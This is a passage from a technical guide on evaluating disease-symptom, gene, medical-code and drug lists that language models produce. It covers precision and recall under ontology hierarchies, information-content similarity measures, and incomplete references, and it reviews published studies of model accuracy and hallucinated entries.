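Whether a listed term deserves credit depends on whether it is broader or narrower than the reference term. Ontologies of this kind follow what *PhenUMA* calls the "true path rule", by which anything linked to a term is also linked to all the broader terms above it. For example, the limb disorder acheiropody has the feature "humeral hypoplasia", so it also has the broader feature "aplasia/hypoplasia of the humerus". Likewise, if the reference lists focal seizures for a disease and a model lists "seizure", the model's answer is true but vague. It should count as correct when calculating precision, but it should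 not raise recall, because the specific feature in the reference is still missing.

If the model lists "focal seizure" and the reference has only "seizure", the match should raise recall but not precision. A focal seizure is a seizure, so the list covers the reference entry. But the reference doesn't say whether the seizures are focal, so that detail may be false.

| Treatment of the seizure pair | Precision | Recall | Jaccard |
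|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Full credit | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Listed term is broader, credit for precision only | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Listed term is narrower, credit for recall only | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The Jaccard index cannot give credit in only one direction, so it stays at 0.19 unless the scorer counts the pair as a full match.

Full credit can inflate scores when several listed terms fall under one reference term. If a model lists three kinds of seizure and the reference has only "seizure", the model gets three correct items for one reference term. Allowing each reference term to match only one listed term prevents this.

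Open lists have the same problem on a larger scale. Mondo's entry for developmental and epileptic encephalopathy, a group of severe childhood epilepsies, has more than 100 subtypes below it, most of them defined by a single gene. Depending on the scoring rule, a model that gives the general name gets credit for one disease or for more than a hundred. Rayeed and colleagues used a strict rule when they searched texts for diseases, and did not count "liver disease" as a mention of cirrhosis. The general name is not enough for a diagnostic tool, though it probably is for a group that only wants varied sentences.

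### Partial credit for related terms

A scorer can give credit according to how closely two terms are related in the ontology, instead of deciding each pair by rule. The obvious method is to count the links between the terms, but some links span a much larger difference in meaning than others. Resnik's 1995 paper *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* gives an example from a general English word hierarchy, in which "rabbit ears" is one link from "television antenna" and "phytoplankton" is also one link from "living thing".

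Resnik's alternative starts from how informative a term is. A feature that half of all diseases share reveals little about any one of them, whereas a feature of ten diseases reveals a lot. If $n_t$ of the $N$ diseases in a reference have term $t$ or any narrower term below it, the information content of $t$ is

$$IC(t)=-\ln\frac{n_t}{N}$$

The similarity of two terms is the information content of their most informative common ancestor (MICA), where each term counts as its own ancestor.

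In an invented reference of 8,000 diseases, 4,000 have an abnormality of the nervous system, 2,000 have seizures, 400 have migraine and 200 have focal seizures. The information content of these terms is 0.69, 1.39, 3.00 and 3.69, respectively. The most informative common ancestor of "focal seizure" and "seizure" is "seizure", so their similarity is its information content, 1.39. If the most informative common ancestor of "focal seizure" and "migraine" is "abnormality of the nervous system", their similarity is 0.69.

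These values have no fixed maximum. Lin's measure, one of several that Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *INDIGENA*, used to match diseases with genes, puts them on a scale from 0 to 1 by taking the terms' own information content into account:

$$\text{sim}_{\text{Lin}}(a,b)=\frac{2\,IC(\text{MICA}(a,b))}{IC(a)+IC(b)}$$

The seizure pair now scores 0.55 and the migraine pair 0.21, while identical terms score 1.

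To compare two whole lists $A$ and $B$, the scorer finds the best match in $B$ for each term in $A$, averages the results, does the same in the other direction and takes the mean:

$$\text{sim}(A\to B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\max_{b\in B}\text{sim}(a,b),\qquad \text{sim}(A,B)=\tfrac12\big[\text{sim}(A\to B)+\text{sim}(B\to A)\big]$$

Groza and colleagues used this average with Resnik's similarity and then normalised the result. They describe dividing by the sum of $\text{sim}(A,A)$ and $\text{sim}(B,B)$, but then even identical lists would score only 0.5, and some of their median scores were about 0.55. They presumably divided by the average of these two values, which gives identical lists a score of 1.

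The result can be much higher than the Jaccard index. In the ten-symptom example, suppose that the four shared symptoms score 1, the seizure pair scores 0.55 and every other symptom's best match scores 0.2. The average is 0.56 from the list to the reference and 0.44 from the reference to the list, so the overall similarity is 0.50, while the Jaccard index is 0.19.

Even a wrong list could get part of that 0.50. If every symptom in a completely wrong list had a best match of 0.2, the list would still score 0.20. A similarity score therefore needs a baseline, which the user can get by scoring the same list against the features of an unrelated disease. Giordano and Razniewski made a similar comparison for their crawls. On one measure based on embeddings, runs on the same topic scored between 0.86 and 0.89, while runs on unrelated topics still scored 0.44. The Jaccard index for the unrelated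 runs was zero.

Another option, SimGIC, adds all the broader terms to both lists and then computes a Jaccard index in which each term counts in proportion to its information content:

$$\text{SimGIC}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{t\in A^{+}\cap B^{+}} IC(t)}{\sum_{t\in A^{+}\cup B^{+}} IC(t)}$$

Here $A^{+}$ is $A$ together with all its ancestors. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf ranked candidate genes for diseases by the similarity of their features. With best-match averaging, the correct gene ranked 165th on average using Lin's measure and 176th using Resnik's, compared with 275th using SimGIC, which favours best-match averaging for finding genes. Nobody seems to have tested which measure agrees best with a doctor's opinion of a symptom list.

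Resnik compared information content with human judgement, but for everyday nouns. On 28 pairs of words, its correlation with people's similarity ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for counting links and 0.90 for one person's ratings against the average. The method also rated "tobacco" as more similar to "horse" than to "alcohol", because "horse" is slang for heroin and the program classed both tobacco and heroin as narcotics. A wrong identifier can distort a symptom list's score in the same way, so partial credit does not make up for careless normalisation.

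### True items that the reference lacks

All these scores count an item as wrong if it is missing from the reference. Database researchers call this the closed-world assumption. It is reasonable when a formal decision determines the answer, such as which uses of a drug the FDA has approved. For most medical facts, the open-world assumption fits better. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) explains that under this assumption, the truth of a missing statement is unknown.

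*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines recall against an ideal database that contains every true statement on a subject. Real databases are incomplete because their sources have gaps, some documents are inaccessible, extraction software misses facts and curators have limited time. Of the 10,892 diseases in Orphanet, only 4,281 have any recorded features, so every symptom a model listed for the other 61% would be scored as false.

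If the reference entries are true and the matching is correct, measured precision can't be higher than true precision, but measured recall can be higher or lower than true recall. Suppose the disease in the example really has 20 symptoms, 5 of which are missing from the reference. If the model's list includes 3 of those 5, its true precision is 0.70 and its true recall is 7/20, or 0.35. If it includes none of them, its true precision is 0.40 and its true recall is 0.20.

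Groza and colleagues checked 130 such missing items, all features that two commercial models had listed for genetic diseases. They chose them from areas of the HPO that Orphanet's entries did not cover, where they expected the most invented features. About 27% were already in OMIM, including short stature in coxopodopatellar syndrome, another 42% had support in published case reports, and 31% were invalid. Scoring against Orphanet alone would have marked all 130 as errors, which clearly overstates the error rate. Some of the published evidence may be weak, since a feature seen in one patient could be a coincidence.

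For some relations, even the ideal database is hard to define. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of hobbies. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should also count. What counts as a symptom is similarly vague. Some of the invalid features that Groza and colleagues found were consequences of the disease rather than direct features of it, and another reviewer might have accepted them. One example is respiratory distress in COFS syndrome, a severe inherited disorder.

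### References that disagree

Two expert-made references can give the same list different scores. Haendel, Vasilevsky and colleagues (2020), in *How many rare diseases are there?*, combined five major sources and counted 10,393 rare diseases, well above the commonly cited figure of about 7,000. They found 6,370 of them in three or more sources and 4,023 in only one. These two groups add up to the total, which would leave no disease in exactly two sources. That is hard to believe, so the split is probably only approximate. Even so, a list that scores perfectly against one source could have much lower precision against another.

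Differences in scope explain much of this. Some vocabularies leave out chromosomal disorders, and others leave out rare diseases caused by toxins. Definitions of rarity also differ. Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels in young children, is rare in Europe but affects 1 in 324 children in Japan. Mondo's curators calculate that all their authoritative sources agree on only about 35% of the diseases in its rare-disease subset, partly because Orphanet counts only disorders, while two American organisations also count subtypes.

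Links between references are another source of disagreement. Vasilevsky and colleagues found that the Human Disease Ontology linked "skin melanoma" to two OMIM entries that describe a susceptibility to melanoma rather than the cancer. A program that followed those links would accept a risk factor as a disease. The references also change over time. Mondo has a new release every month, and its curators recently reorganised the alpha-thalassaemias, a group of inherited blood disorders that previously had only two subtypes.

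A user can deal with this by recording the release of each reference and scoring the list against each one separately. Combining the references gives a fairer test of precision, because an item then counts as an error only if every source lacks it. Items that several sources share are a better target for recall, because most experts would include them.

### Checking a sample by hand

A hand review can settle cases that the reference cannot, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that a doctor checks 100 randomly chosen items and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^{100}$. It falls to 5% when $p$ is just under 3%, so an error rate of about 3% is still compatible with a perfect sample. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the general version to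 surgeons who reported operations without complications. After $n$ cases with no events, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}\qquad (n>30)$$

This is the rule of three. Getting the limit down to 1% takes 300 items without an error.

The rule assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole. This is true of a large conditional collection, such as ten symptoms for each disease in Orphanet, where a 3% error rate would mean more than 3,000 false statements. For the open list of 255 diseases, a sample of 100 is a large share, so the limit is somewhat lower, but the 155 unchecked names could still include up to five wrong ones.

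When the reviewer does find errors, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the error rate in the sample. For the 31% of invalid features among the 130 that Groza and colleagues reviewed, the interval runs from about 23% to 39%.

The sample has to be random, because the first 100 lines of an elicited list probably contain the best-known diseases. Even a random sample can include too few items from a small subgroup to estimate its error rate well. If only 20 of the 100 items are rare diseases and all 20 are correct, the error rate for rare diseases could be as high as 14%. A user who is worried about errors among rare diseases should sample them separately.

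Reviewers also make mistakes. The two annotators who marked each abstract in the NCBI disease corpus agreed 87.5% of the time, according to *DNorm*. If a reviewer notices only 80% of errors and finds none in a sample of 100, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 3.75% instead of 3%. Having two people review the items independently gives some idea of how many errors they miss.

Checking the items on a list, even all of them, cannot reveal what the list omits. To estimate recall by hand, the reviewer has to draw a random sample of diseases from the task's own texts and look for each one in the list.

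## How well models list the symptoms and genes of diseases

Much of the evidence on symptom and gene lists comes from Groza and colleagues, who asked six models about every disease in Orphanet. Two were the commercial models GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other four were open models, whose weights anyone can download, and ranged in size from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. The researchers compared the answers with Orphanet's annotations and with a separate set that the HPO project maintains for diseases in OMIM.

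### Few exact matches on symptoms

The median Jaccard index was below 0.10 for every model and below 0.05 for three of the smaller open ones. When Groza and colleagues limited the Orphanet comparison to frequent features, the medians were still only 0.11 for Claude and 0.09 for GPT-4o, even though frequent features should be easier to name because more descriptions of a disease mention them.

Unrecognised wording explains little of this, because the software matched a median of 95% of each model's phrases to at least one HPO term. Simpler matching misses many more. Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, had ChatGPT generate 5,466 disease-symptom pairs and looked up the names in two ontologies. They found 99% of the disease names but only 61% of the symptom names, even after checking synonyms. Many of the missing names were real symptoms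 in everyday or overly detailed language, such as "facial redness" and "rapid weight loss", so a user who deleted every name that failed this lookup would lose many good symptoms.

With partial credit for related terms, the commercial models reached a median similarity of about 0.55 and the open models about 0.40. Many of the listed features were therefore at least close to the recorded ones, but 0.55 is not very high when even unrelated lists get some credit. Few diseases scored much better. When Groza and colleagues raised the similarity they required from 0.40 to 0.60, the number of diseases that passed fell by more than half for every model. The best lists included those for Li-Fraumeni syndrome, an inherited tendency to develop cancer, and two inherited disorders of heart rhythm.

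The smaller open models wrote short lists with very general terms, such as "intellectual disability" and "global developmental delay". Many rare diseases have these features, so they are fairly safe guesses for a model that has learned little about the disease. General terms rarely match a specific entry exactly but are related to many entries, so a list that scores much higher on similarity than on exact overlap may contain little that is specific to the disease.

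Groza and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a disease's prevalence and either score, although one would expect worse lists for rarer diseases. For example, the lists for pseudopseudohypoparathyroidism, an extremely rare hormonal disorder, were about as good as those for tuberous sclerosis, which is much better known. They concluded that the models do not simply reflect how often a disease comes up on the web.

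That conclusion is probably too strong. Every disease in Orphanet is rare, so the test did not compare rare diseases with common ones such as asthma. The scores were also low throughout, which leaves little room for a correlation. And diseases in both reference databases had better lists than those only in Orphanet, which suggests that the amount written about a disease does matter.

### Better results on genes

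The models did much better on causal genes. Claude had a reported median recall of 0.64 against the combined gene lists of OMIM and Orphanet, GPT-4o had 0.61, and the open models ranged from 0.35 to 0.50, with larger models generally doing better. The figures that Groza and colleagues call medians are more likely to be averages of some kind, because most diseases with a known causal gene have only one, and recall for such a disease can only be 0 or 1.

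They are also hard to compare directly with the symptom scores, because recall is more lenient than the Jaccard index. If a model's list is as long as the reference, a Jaccard index of 0.10 corresponds to a recall of 0.18, which is still far below 0.64.

Groza and colleagues attribute models' better performance on genes than on symptoms mainly to naming. Papers use each gene's standard symbol consistently, so the same string appears repeatedly next to the disease's name in the training text. Symptoms are described in many ways, often in case reports that are scarce or behind paywalls. The size of the task must also matter. If a model has learned one important fact about a disease, that fact may well be its gene, which is enough for full marks, while a symptom list has many features to cover.

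Precision was lower than recall for every model, so the lists contained many extra genes. A symptom missing from the database may be a vaguer version of a listed one, but genes have no such hierarchy, so an unlisted gene is a mistake unless the database is incomplete. Some of the extra genes had support in the literature, such as *FOXG1* for atypical Rett syndrome.

Models trained on biomedical text may not do better. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a test of knowledge about human genes, found that commercial models were generally more accurate than open ones and that biomedical models had no consistent advantage. *SciHorizon-GENE* suggests that research papers and clinical notes contain too little of the detailed, structured information about genes needed to answer its questions.

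### Are the extra symptoms false?

The models listed thousands of features that the databases lack. Groza and colleagues counted a feature as new only if the reference contained neither the term nor its parent or grandparent in the HPO. They then searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for abstracts about each disease, and had three small models judge whether an abstract described the feature as part of the disease. For the typical disease, they found no support for any of the new features. The commercial models listed at least one supported new feature for more diseases than the open models did.

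The result was much better in the hand review described earlier, where only 31% of the 130 features were invalid. Case reports supported features such as failure to thrive in one form of epidermolysis bullosa, a skin-blistering disease, and an abnormally shaped heart in trisomy 5p, a chromosomal disorder.

The two results are compatible because the automatic search was strict. It covered only abstracts and required all three models to agree, whereas a reviewer could accept a case report. The hand review also drew its sample from 1,300 features, all in areas that Orphanet's entries did not cover, so 31% is not an error rate for all symptom lists.

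GPT-4o and Claude often agreed on features that were in neither the databases nor the abstracts. The median Jaccard index between their sets of such features was 0.23, and for genes it was 0.19. The first figure is more than twice the overlap that either model typically had with the curated lists. Groza and colleagues think many of the shared items are hallucinations that both models produce because they learned from similar text, but that others are real features curators haven't recorded yet. They recommend that curators review the shared items first and store unconfirmed ones in a separate category. Agreement between the models is a sensible way to choose what to check, but it doesn't show how many of the shared items are true.

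### Why a poor list can still help with diagnosis

Groza and colleagues also tested whether the lists were useful in LIRICAL, a program that ranks diseases by how well they fit a patient's recorded features. They replaced the HPO project's annotations, which LIRICAL normally uses, with each model's lists in turn. They then ran the program on more than 8,000 published patient profiles and measured how often the correct disease came first, in the top five or in the top ten.

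Every model's lists did worse than the HPO annotations, but Claude's did as well as Orphanet's curated annotations, and GPT-4o's came close. This is surprising because the lists had so little exact overlap with Orphanet.

The explanation lies in how LIRICAL uses a list. For each of the patient's features, it calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how common the feature is among patients with the disease divided by how common it is among other patients. If the features are treated as independent, the odds that the patient has disease $D$ are

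$$\frac{P(D\mid f_1,\dots,f_n)}{P(\text{not }D\mid f_1,\dots,f_n)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(f_i\mid D)}{P(f_i\mid \text{not }D)}$$

where $f_1,\dots,f_n$ are the patient's features.

Suppose a patient has five features, and the correct disease causes all of them. Two are distinctive, with a likelihood ratio of 100 each, and three are common, with a ratio of 3 each. A feature missing from a disease's list gets a ratio of 0.1 (these numbers are invented). A rival disease causes only the three common features, and its list is complete.

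| List for the correct disease | Patient's features on the list | Product for the correct disease | Product for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 of 5 | 270,000 | 0.27 |
| Only the distinctive features | 2 of 5 | 10 | 0.27 |
| Only the common features | 3 of 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

If the two diseases are equally common, LIRICAL still ranks the correct one well above the other when its list has only the two distinctive features out of five. If the list has only the three shared features instead, its recall is higher, but LIRICAL can't separate the two diseases. Diagnosis depends on whether the list contains the features that set the disease apart, which neither recall nor the Jaccard index measures.

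False symptoms also affect LIRICAL's results less than they affect the Jaccard index. If the list wrongly includes deafness, nothing changes for a patient who isn't deaf, because the calculation covers only the patient's features. The mistake matters when a deaf patient has some other disease. LIRICAL uses the structure of the HPO, so a nearby term can still contribute when there is no exact match.

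The result depends on which patients were in the test. The profiles covered 516 diseases, less than 5% of those in Orphanet, with between 1 and 462 patients per disease. A model may well have better lists for these diseases, which have published case descriptions, than for the rest. In one version of the test, Groza and colleagues left out diseases for which a model had no usable features, which hides the worst lists. They ran another version on only the diseases that every source covered, which is the fairer way to compare the models.

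They also asked the models to diagnose the patients directly from their features. The models rarely put the correct disease in their top ten for more than 10% of patients. Accepting a broader disease name helped, but the rankings based on elicited lists still covered roughly three times as many diseases. A model that answers directly has to produce the disease's name itself, whereas LIRICAL compares a fixed set of candidates, so it can't miss a rare disease just because a model fails to name it.

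In a final test, the researchers added the new features that GPT-4o and Claude had in common to the curated annotations. This improved the rankings by only about 0.5% with the HPO annotations, or about 40 of the 8,000 patients if the figure is in percentage points. The improvement was larger with Orphanet's annotations, which had more gaps to fill, so a model's list is most useful where the curated data are incomplete.

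### Newer models and longer descriptions

All six models are old by late-2026 standards. In *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) did a similar substitution test with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. For each of 1,320 rare diseases, each model wrote a ten-part profile rather than a bare list, covering topics such as symptoms, causes and tests. The researchers then used software to extract the medical concepts from each profile. For comparison, they used expert-written reports on the same diseases from the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), a US charity.

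They ranked diseases for 9,290 patients in two stages. In the first, a search program compared each patient's description with every profile. The correct disease came first for 61.3% of patients when the program used the NORD reports and 69.0% when it used Claude's profiles. In the second stage, another program compared each patient more closely with the top 20 diseases, and the figures rose to 83.7% and about 86%. All four models' profiles gave better overall rankings than the NORD reports.

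Three of the models could search the web, so their profiles are not elicited lists in the sense used here. Claude read more than 320,000 tokens per disease, most of them from web pages. DeepSeek R1 had no web access, and its profiles also beat the expert reports. This is the best evidence so far that a model can write useful descriptions of rare diseases from memory. But the profiles were compared with prose reports, not with the HPO's annotations, which had beaten every model in the earlier test. NORD had also already written about these diseases in depth, so they are probably better known than the average disease in Orphanet.

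Two clinicians compared the profiles with the NORD reports for four diseases and generally preferred the models' versions. They complained that NORD's report on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, followed outdated guidelines. Their ratings did not predict which profiles worked best in the ranking test, and four diseases are too few to show much about accuracy.

Yan and colleagues also used the profiles to pick out patients with this lung disease from hospital records. o3's profile lacked key terms for scarring of the lungs, which probably explains why it did worst at separating these patients from people with other lung diseases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.73 or less, depending on how the researchers weighted the terms, while all the other sources scored above 0.80. When the comparison group was patients whom doctors had suspected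 of having the disease, o3's profile did best on average. Terms about scarring help less in that comparison because the records of suspected patients also contain many of them.

Asking a model directly for a diagnosis now works much better than it did for Groza and colleagues. On 6,364 patients described in ordinary prose, GPT-5 ranked the correct disease first slightly more often than a system that combined the four sets of profiles. GPT-5 may have seen some of these cases in training, since they came from published reports. On 674 other patients, whose descriptions came from lists of HPO terms, the combined system ranked the correct disease first more than twice as often as GPT-5.

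Even a capable model seems to benefit from having a disease's features written out. Yan and colleagues found that the second stage worked less well for every source when the program saw only the names of the diseases. *LA-MARRVEL* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to rank a patient's candidate genes. Removing the diseases' features from the prompt worsened the rankings nearly as much as removing all the information about the diseases. A model gets much less information from the name "Stormorken syndrome", for example, than from a list that includes short stature, muscle disease and nosebleeds.

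Tests of still newer models are harder to interpret. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that uses features and probabilities elicited from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 for 18 diseases. Its developers had no real patient data that matched these lists, so they tested it on artificial patients created from probabilities that a model also supplied. The system can do well on such patients even if the model is wrong about the diseases.

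### Lists of disease codes

Hospitals and researchers often need a list of codes rather than names. For example, to find every patient with diabetes in a set of health records, they need all the codes doctors may have used for it. Most diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) or from SNOMED CT, a more detailed clinical vocabulary. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) hosts thousands of expert-made code lists, called value sets, which serve as a reference for testing models.

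Mukherjee, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Then Classify*, asked GPT-4o to produce 3,744 of these lists from their titles and the names of the permitted vocabularies. Its precision averaged 0.169 and its recall 0.100. Of the codes it returned, 48.6% did not occur in any of the test lists. Mukherjee and colleagues call these hallucinations, though some may be real codes that the test lists don't include.

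The average F1 score was 0.277 for one group of diagnosis lists but 0.029 for another, which needed long runs of SNOMED codes. Scores also fell as lists got longer, from 0.164 for lists of up to five codes to 0.014 for lists of more than 150. Part of that drop may come from the set-up, which required the model to write each code with its vocabulary and full name and limited its answer to 4,096 tokens. That probably leaves room for little more than a hundred codes.

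These scores mostly measure how well a model remembers arbitrary numbers, because an answer with the correct name but a wrong digit in its code counted as an error. Such errors are common. In *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant*, GPT-4 was given the official descriptions of 100 diagnosis codes and returned the correct code for only 47. Schmid, Salgado and colleagues found in *Are Today's Large Language Models Ready to Take Over SNOMED Coding* that their best model, ChatGPT-4o, got both the name and the code right in only 31% of its answers. Hamed and colleagues found similar problems with the identifiers that ChatGPT attached to diseases and symptoms. It is therefore much safer to ask a model for names and look up the codes in the vocabulary.

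Models are better at recognising the right codes than at producing them. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their test on 95 lists of up to 50 codes, and this time also gave GPT-4o a set of candidates taken from similar expert lists:

| GPT-4o's task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the codes from memory | 0.131 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| Choose from the candidates | 0.284 | 0.456 | 0.294 |

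Recall rose more than fivefold. In *RASC+* (Mukherjee, 2026), a follow-up with a better set of candidates, GPT-5 got an F1 score of 0.549 on the full test. The study did not test GPT-5 on writing the lists from memory, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

In *Leveraging Large-Language Models for Medical Code List Creation*, Ochs, Sandu and colleagues (2025) tested recognition exhaustively by having o3-mini judge all 16,287 codes in a version of ICD-10 for each of 17 common groups of illnesses, such as heart failure. When they kept every code that the model didn't consider completely irrelevant, they missed only one code from the published lists. But only 6.1% of the codes they kept were correct, or about 15 wrong codes for every right one. The method is good for discarding irrelevant codes, but it leaves a person with many still to check.

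The expert lists have mistakes too. *Phecoder* cites a comparison of three hand-made ICD lists for finding people who had attempted suicide, in which the lists found between 30.7% and 56.3% of them, judged against a survey. *Evaluating the effectiveness of using Large Language Models* (Swerdel, Dymshyts and colleagues, 2025) compared expert lists for 15 mostly common conditions with lists that GPT-4o had selected from SNOMED candidates, and found errors in both. For obesity, GPT-4o wrongly included "increased body mass index" and the experts wrongly included "localized adiposity". For angina, the experts included "chest pain", which has many other causes.

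Swerdel and colleagues also checked which patients each list would identify in a large insurance database. For 13 of the 15 conditions, the lists identified mostly the same patients. One exception was plaque psoriasis, for which most patients were identified only by the experts' list. GPT-4o had left out the general code "psoriasis" because it estimated that fewer than 95% of patients with that code have the plaque form. This one omission caused most of the difference, so counting matching codes would hardly have shown the problem.

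### Written answers about common conditions

Current models answer questions about familiar conditions very well when the answer is a few paragraphs long. In July 2026, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, asked five chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 15 questions about rectal prolapse, a condition in which part of the rectum slips out of place. The questions came from popular web searches and included "What are the common symptoms of rectal prolapse?"

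Specialists rated 69 of the 75 answers (92%) as fully accurate and found no harmful advice. Before scoring, they had used clinical guidelines to draw up a checklist of key points for each question, and the median answer covered 91.7% of these points. For ten of the questions, the checklist included information that could affect how soon a patient gets care or which treatment they choose. Six of the 50 answers to those questions left out some of this information. Five of the six came from DeepSeek and one from Gemini.

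Answers could score almost perfectly for accuracy despite serious omissions, because Zhang and colleagues lowered the accuracy score for an omission only if it made the answer's main conclusion misleading. An answer could therefore be entirely true but leave out a warning sign that means a patient should go to hospital, just as a symptom list can have perfect precision but poor recall.

The 91.7% is far above anything Groza and colleagues found, but Zhang and colleagues used newer models and a much better-known condition, gave half credit for partly covered points, and counted only key points rather than every recorded feature. At least one of the chatbots, Perplexity, was also in search mode, so its answers did not come only from memory.

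In a similar test on bladder cancer, *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 20 questions in Chinese in January 2026, with web search off. Specialists gave each answer 0 if it contradicted the guidelines, 1 if it left out essential information, 2 if it largely agreed with the guidelines and 3 if it agreed completely. No answer contradicted the guidelines. Average scores ranged from 1.49 for Gemini to 2.63 for ChatGPT, and Kimi and Gemini left out more key information than the others. As with rectal prolapse, the models differed mainly in what they left out.

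## How well models know drugs, side effects and contraindications

A user may want a model to list drug names, the conditions a drug treats, its side effects, or the conditions that make it unsafe to take. The drug names form an open list, and the other three are conditional lists.

Few studies have tested such lists directly. Nobody appears to have asked a model for drug names, or for the side effects of a large set of drugs, and scored the answers against SIDER, FDA labels or a drug compendium. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model answers a question about a named drug, which is easier than writing a list.

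### Drug names

Drug names are unusually easy to invent because many have standard endings that show the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to made-up stems, so that "ampicillin" became "dimicillin", and asked ten models about the resulting names. The models treated these names as real drugs more often than they did complete nonsense such as "dimiglimto", and described dimicillin as a treatment for bacterial infections.

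Larger models were no safer. In a multiple-choice version, Llama 3.1 70B and two Gemini models were more likely than models with 7 billion parameters to choose the drug class implied by the name's ending, even though "non-existent drug" was an option. Two models with extra medical training did worst on open questions and often accepted even the complete nonsense. In *Drug or Pokémon?*, Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs.

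In all these tests the researchers supplied the invented names, so the results don't show how often a model would invent one in a list of 300 drugs. Invented names are at least easy to find, because a program can check each name on the list against RxNorm, NLM's standard vocabulary of drug names.

A real name may also have little knowledge behind it. Mo and colleagues took 653 real drugs and measured how the probability of a correct answer changed when they replaced the stem, the ending or both with nonsense. The share of the model's knowledge that comes from the ending alone is

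$$\text{AffixScore}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{\text{ending only}}^{(i)}-p_{\text{nonsense}}^{(i)}}{p_{\text{real name}}^{(i)}-p_{\text{nonsense}}^{(i)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of made-up variants, ten for each drug. Suppose that a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.8 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto. The score is then 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88, so the model knows ampicillin almost entirely as "something ending in -cillin".

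*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a paper from the research institute Ai2, looks most closely at Ai2's own model, OLMo 3 7B. The model's answers depended mainly on the ending of the drug's name for 12% to 18% of the drugs. For another 51% to 59%, they barely differed from its answers about nonsense. The model also confused drugs with similar endings, and described antazoline, an antihistamine, as if it worked like the decongestant naphazoline. When the researchers sampled 70 of the real drugs that it identified mainly by their endings, it chose the right definition for 56 but mentioned the ending in only three of those cases, so users can't rely on its explanations to show when it is guessing.

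### Brand names and generic names

A list of drugs may also contain the same drug twice, once under a brand name such as Advil and once under its generic name, ibuprofen. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in questions from two medical exam collections. Accuracy fell by 4% on average, and Llama 3 70B's fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. The larger models matched brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time in a separate multiple-choice test, but they didn't always use this information when answering the exam questions.

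That 97% is probably too optimistic for less familiar brands. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on Indian outpatient prescriptions. Most of the medication details the models made up were generic names, which they had to infer because the prescriptions did not give them. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. In separate cases, it implied that the product contained the blood thinner clopidogrel, that it was a calcium channel blocker and that it was an opioid. Several models in *DrugRAG* (2025) confused Tavist with the similarly named Tavist ND, which has a different active ingredient.

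Which name a model writes depends on the drug and on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted names in models' answers to questions about mental health treatment:

| Drug | Brand name used, clinician asking | Brand name used, patient asking |
|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 16.5% | 35.3% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13.4% | 36.7% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67.1% | 85.0% |

The percentages are shares of the answers that mentioned the drug, and many of those answers gave both the brand and generic names. Writing the prompt as a clinician therefore reduces brand names but doesn't eliminate them. It is simpler to ask for generic names and map each name in the answers to its active ingredient before counting.

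### What a drug treats

The best direct evidence on indications, the conditions that a drug treats, comes from *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026). It checked GPT-4's answers against PharmacotherapyDB, a catalogue in which physicians recorded 1,145 treatments for 91 diseases. GPT-4 recovered 14.15% of these treatments with a single prompt and 60.26% with a two-stage prompt that broke the question down by biological mechanism.

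A prompt that produces longer answers can raise recall without improving accuracy. Even so, a fourfold difference between two prompts means the first answer was a very poor guide to the model's knowledge.

Newer models do well on pharmacy questions. In *DrugRAG*, GPT-5 answered 92% correctly without looking anything up, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87%, and no model with fewer than 10 billion parameters reached 50%. As with medical exams, these scores don't show how complete a list from the same models would be.

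### Side effects

SIDER lists an average of about 98 side effects per drug, so even a list of 20 correct ones would have an average recall of roughly 20%.

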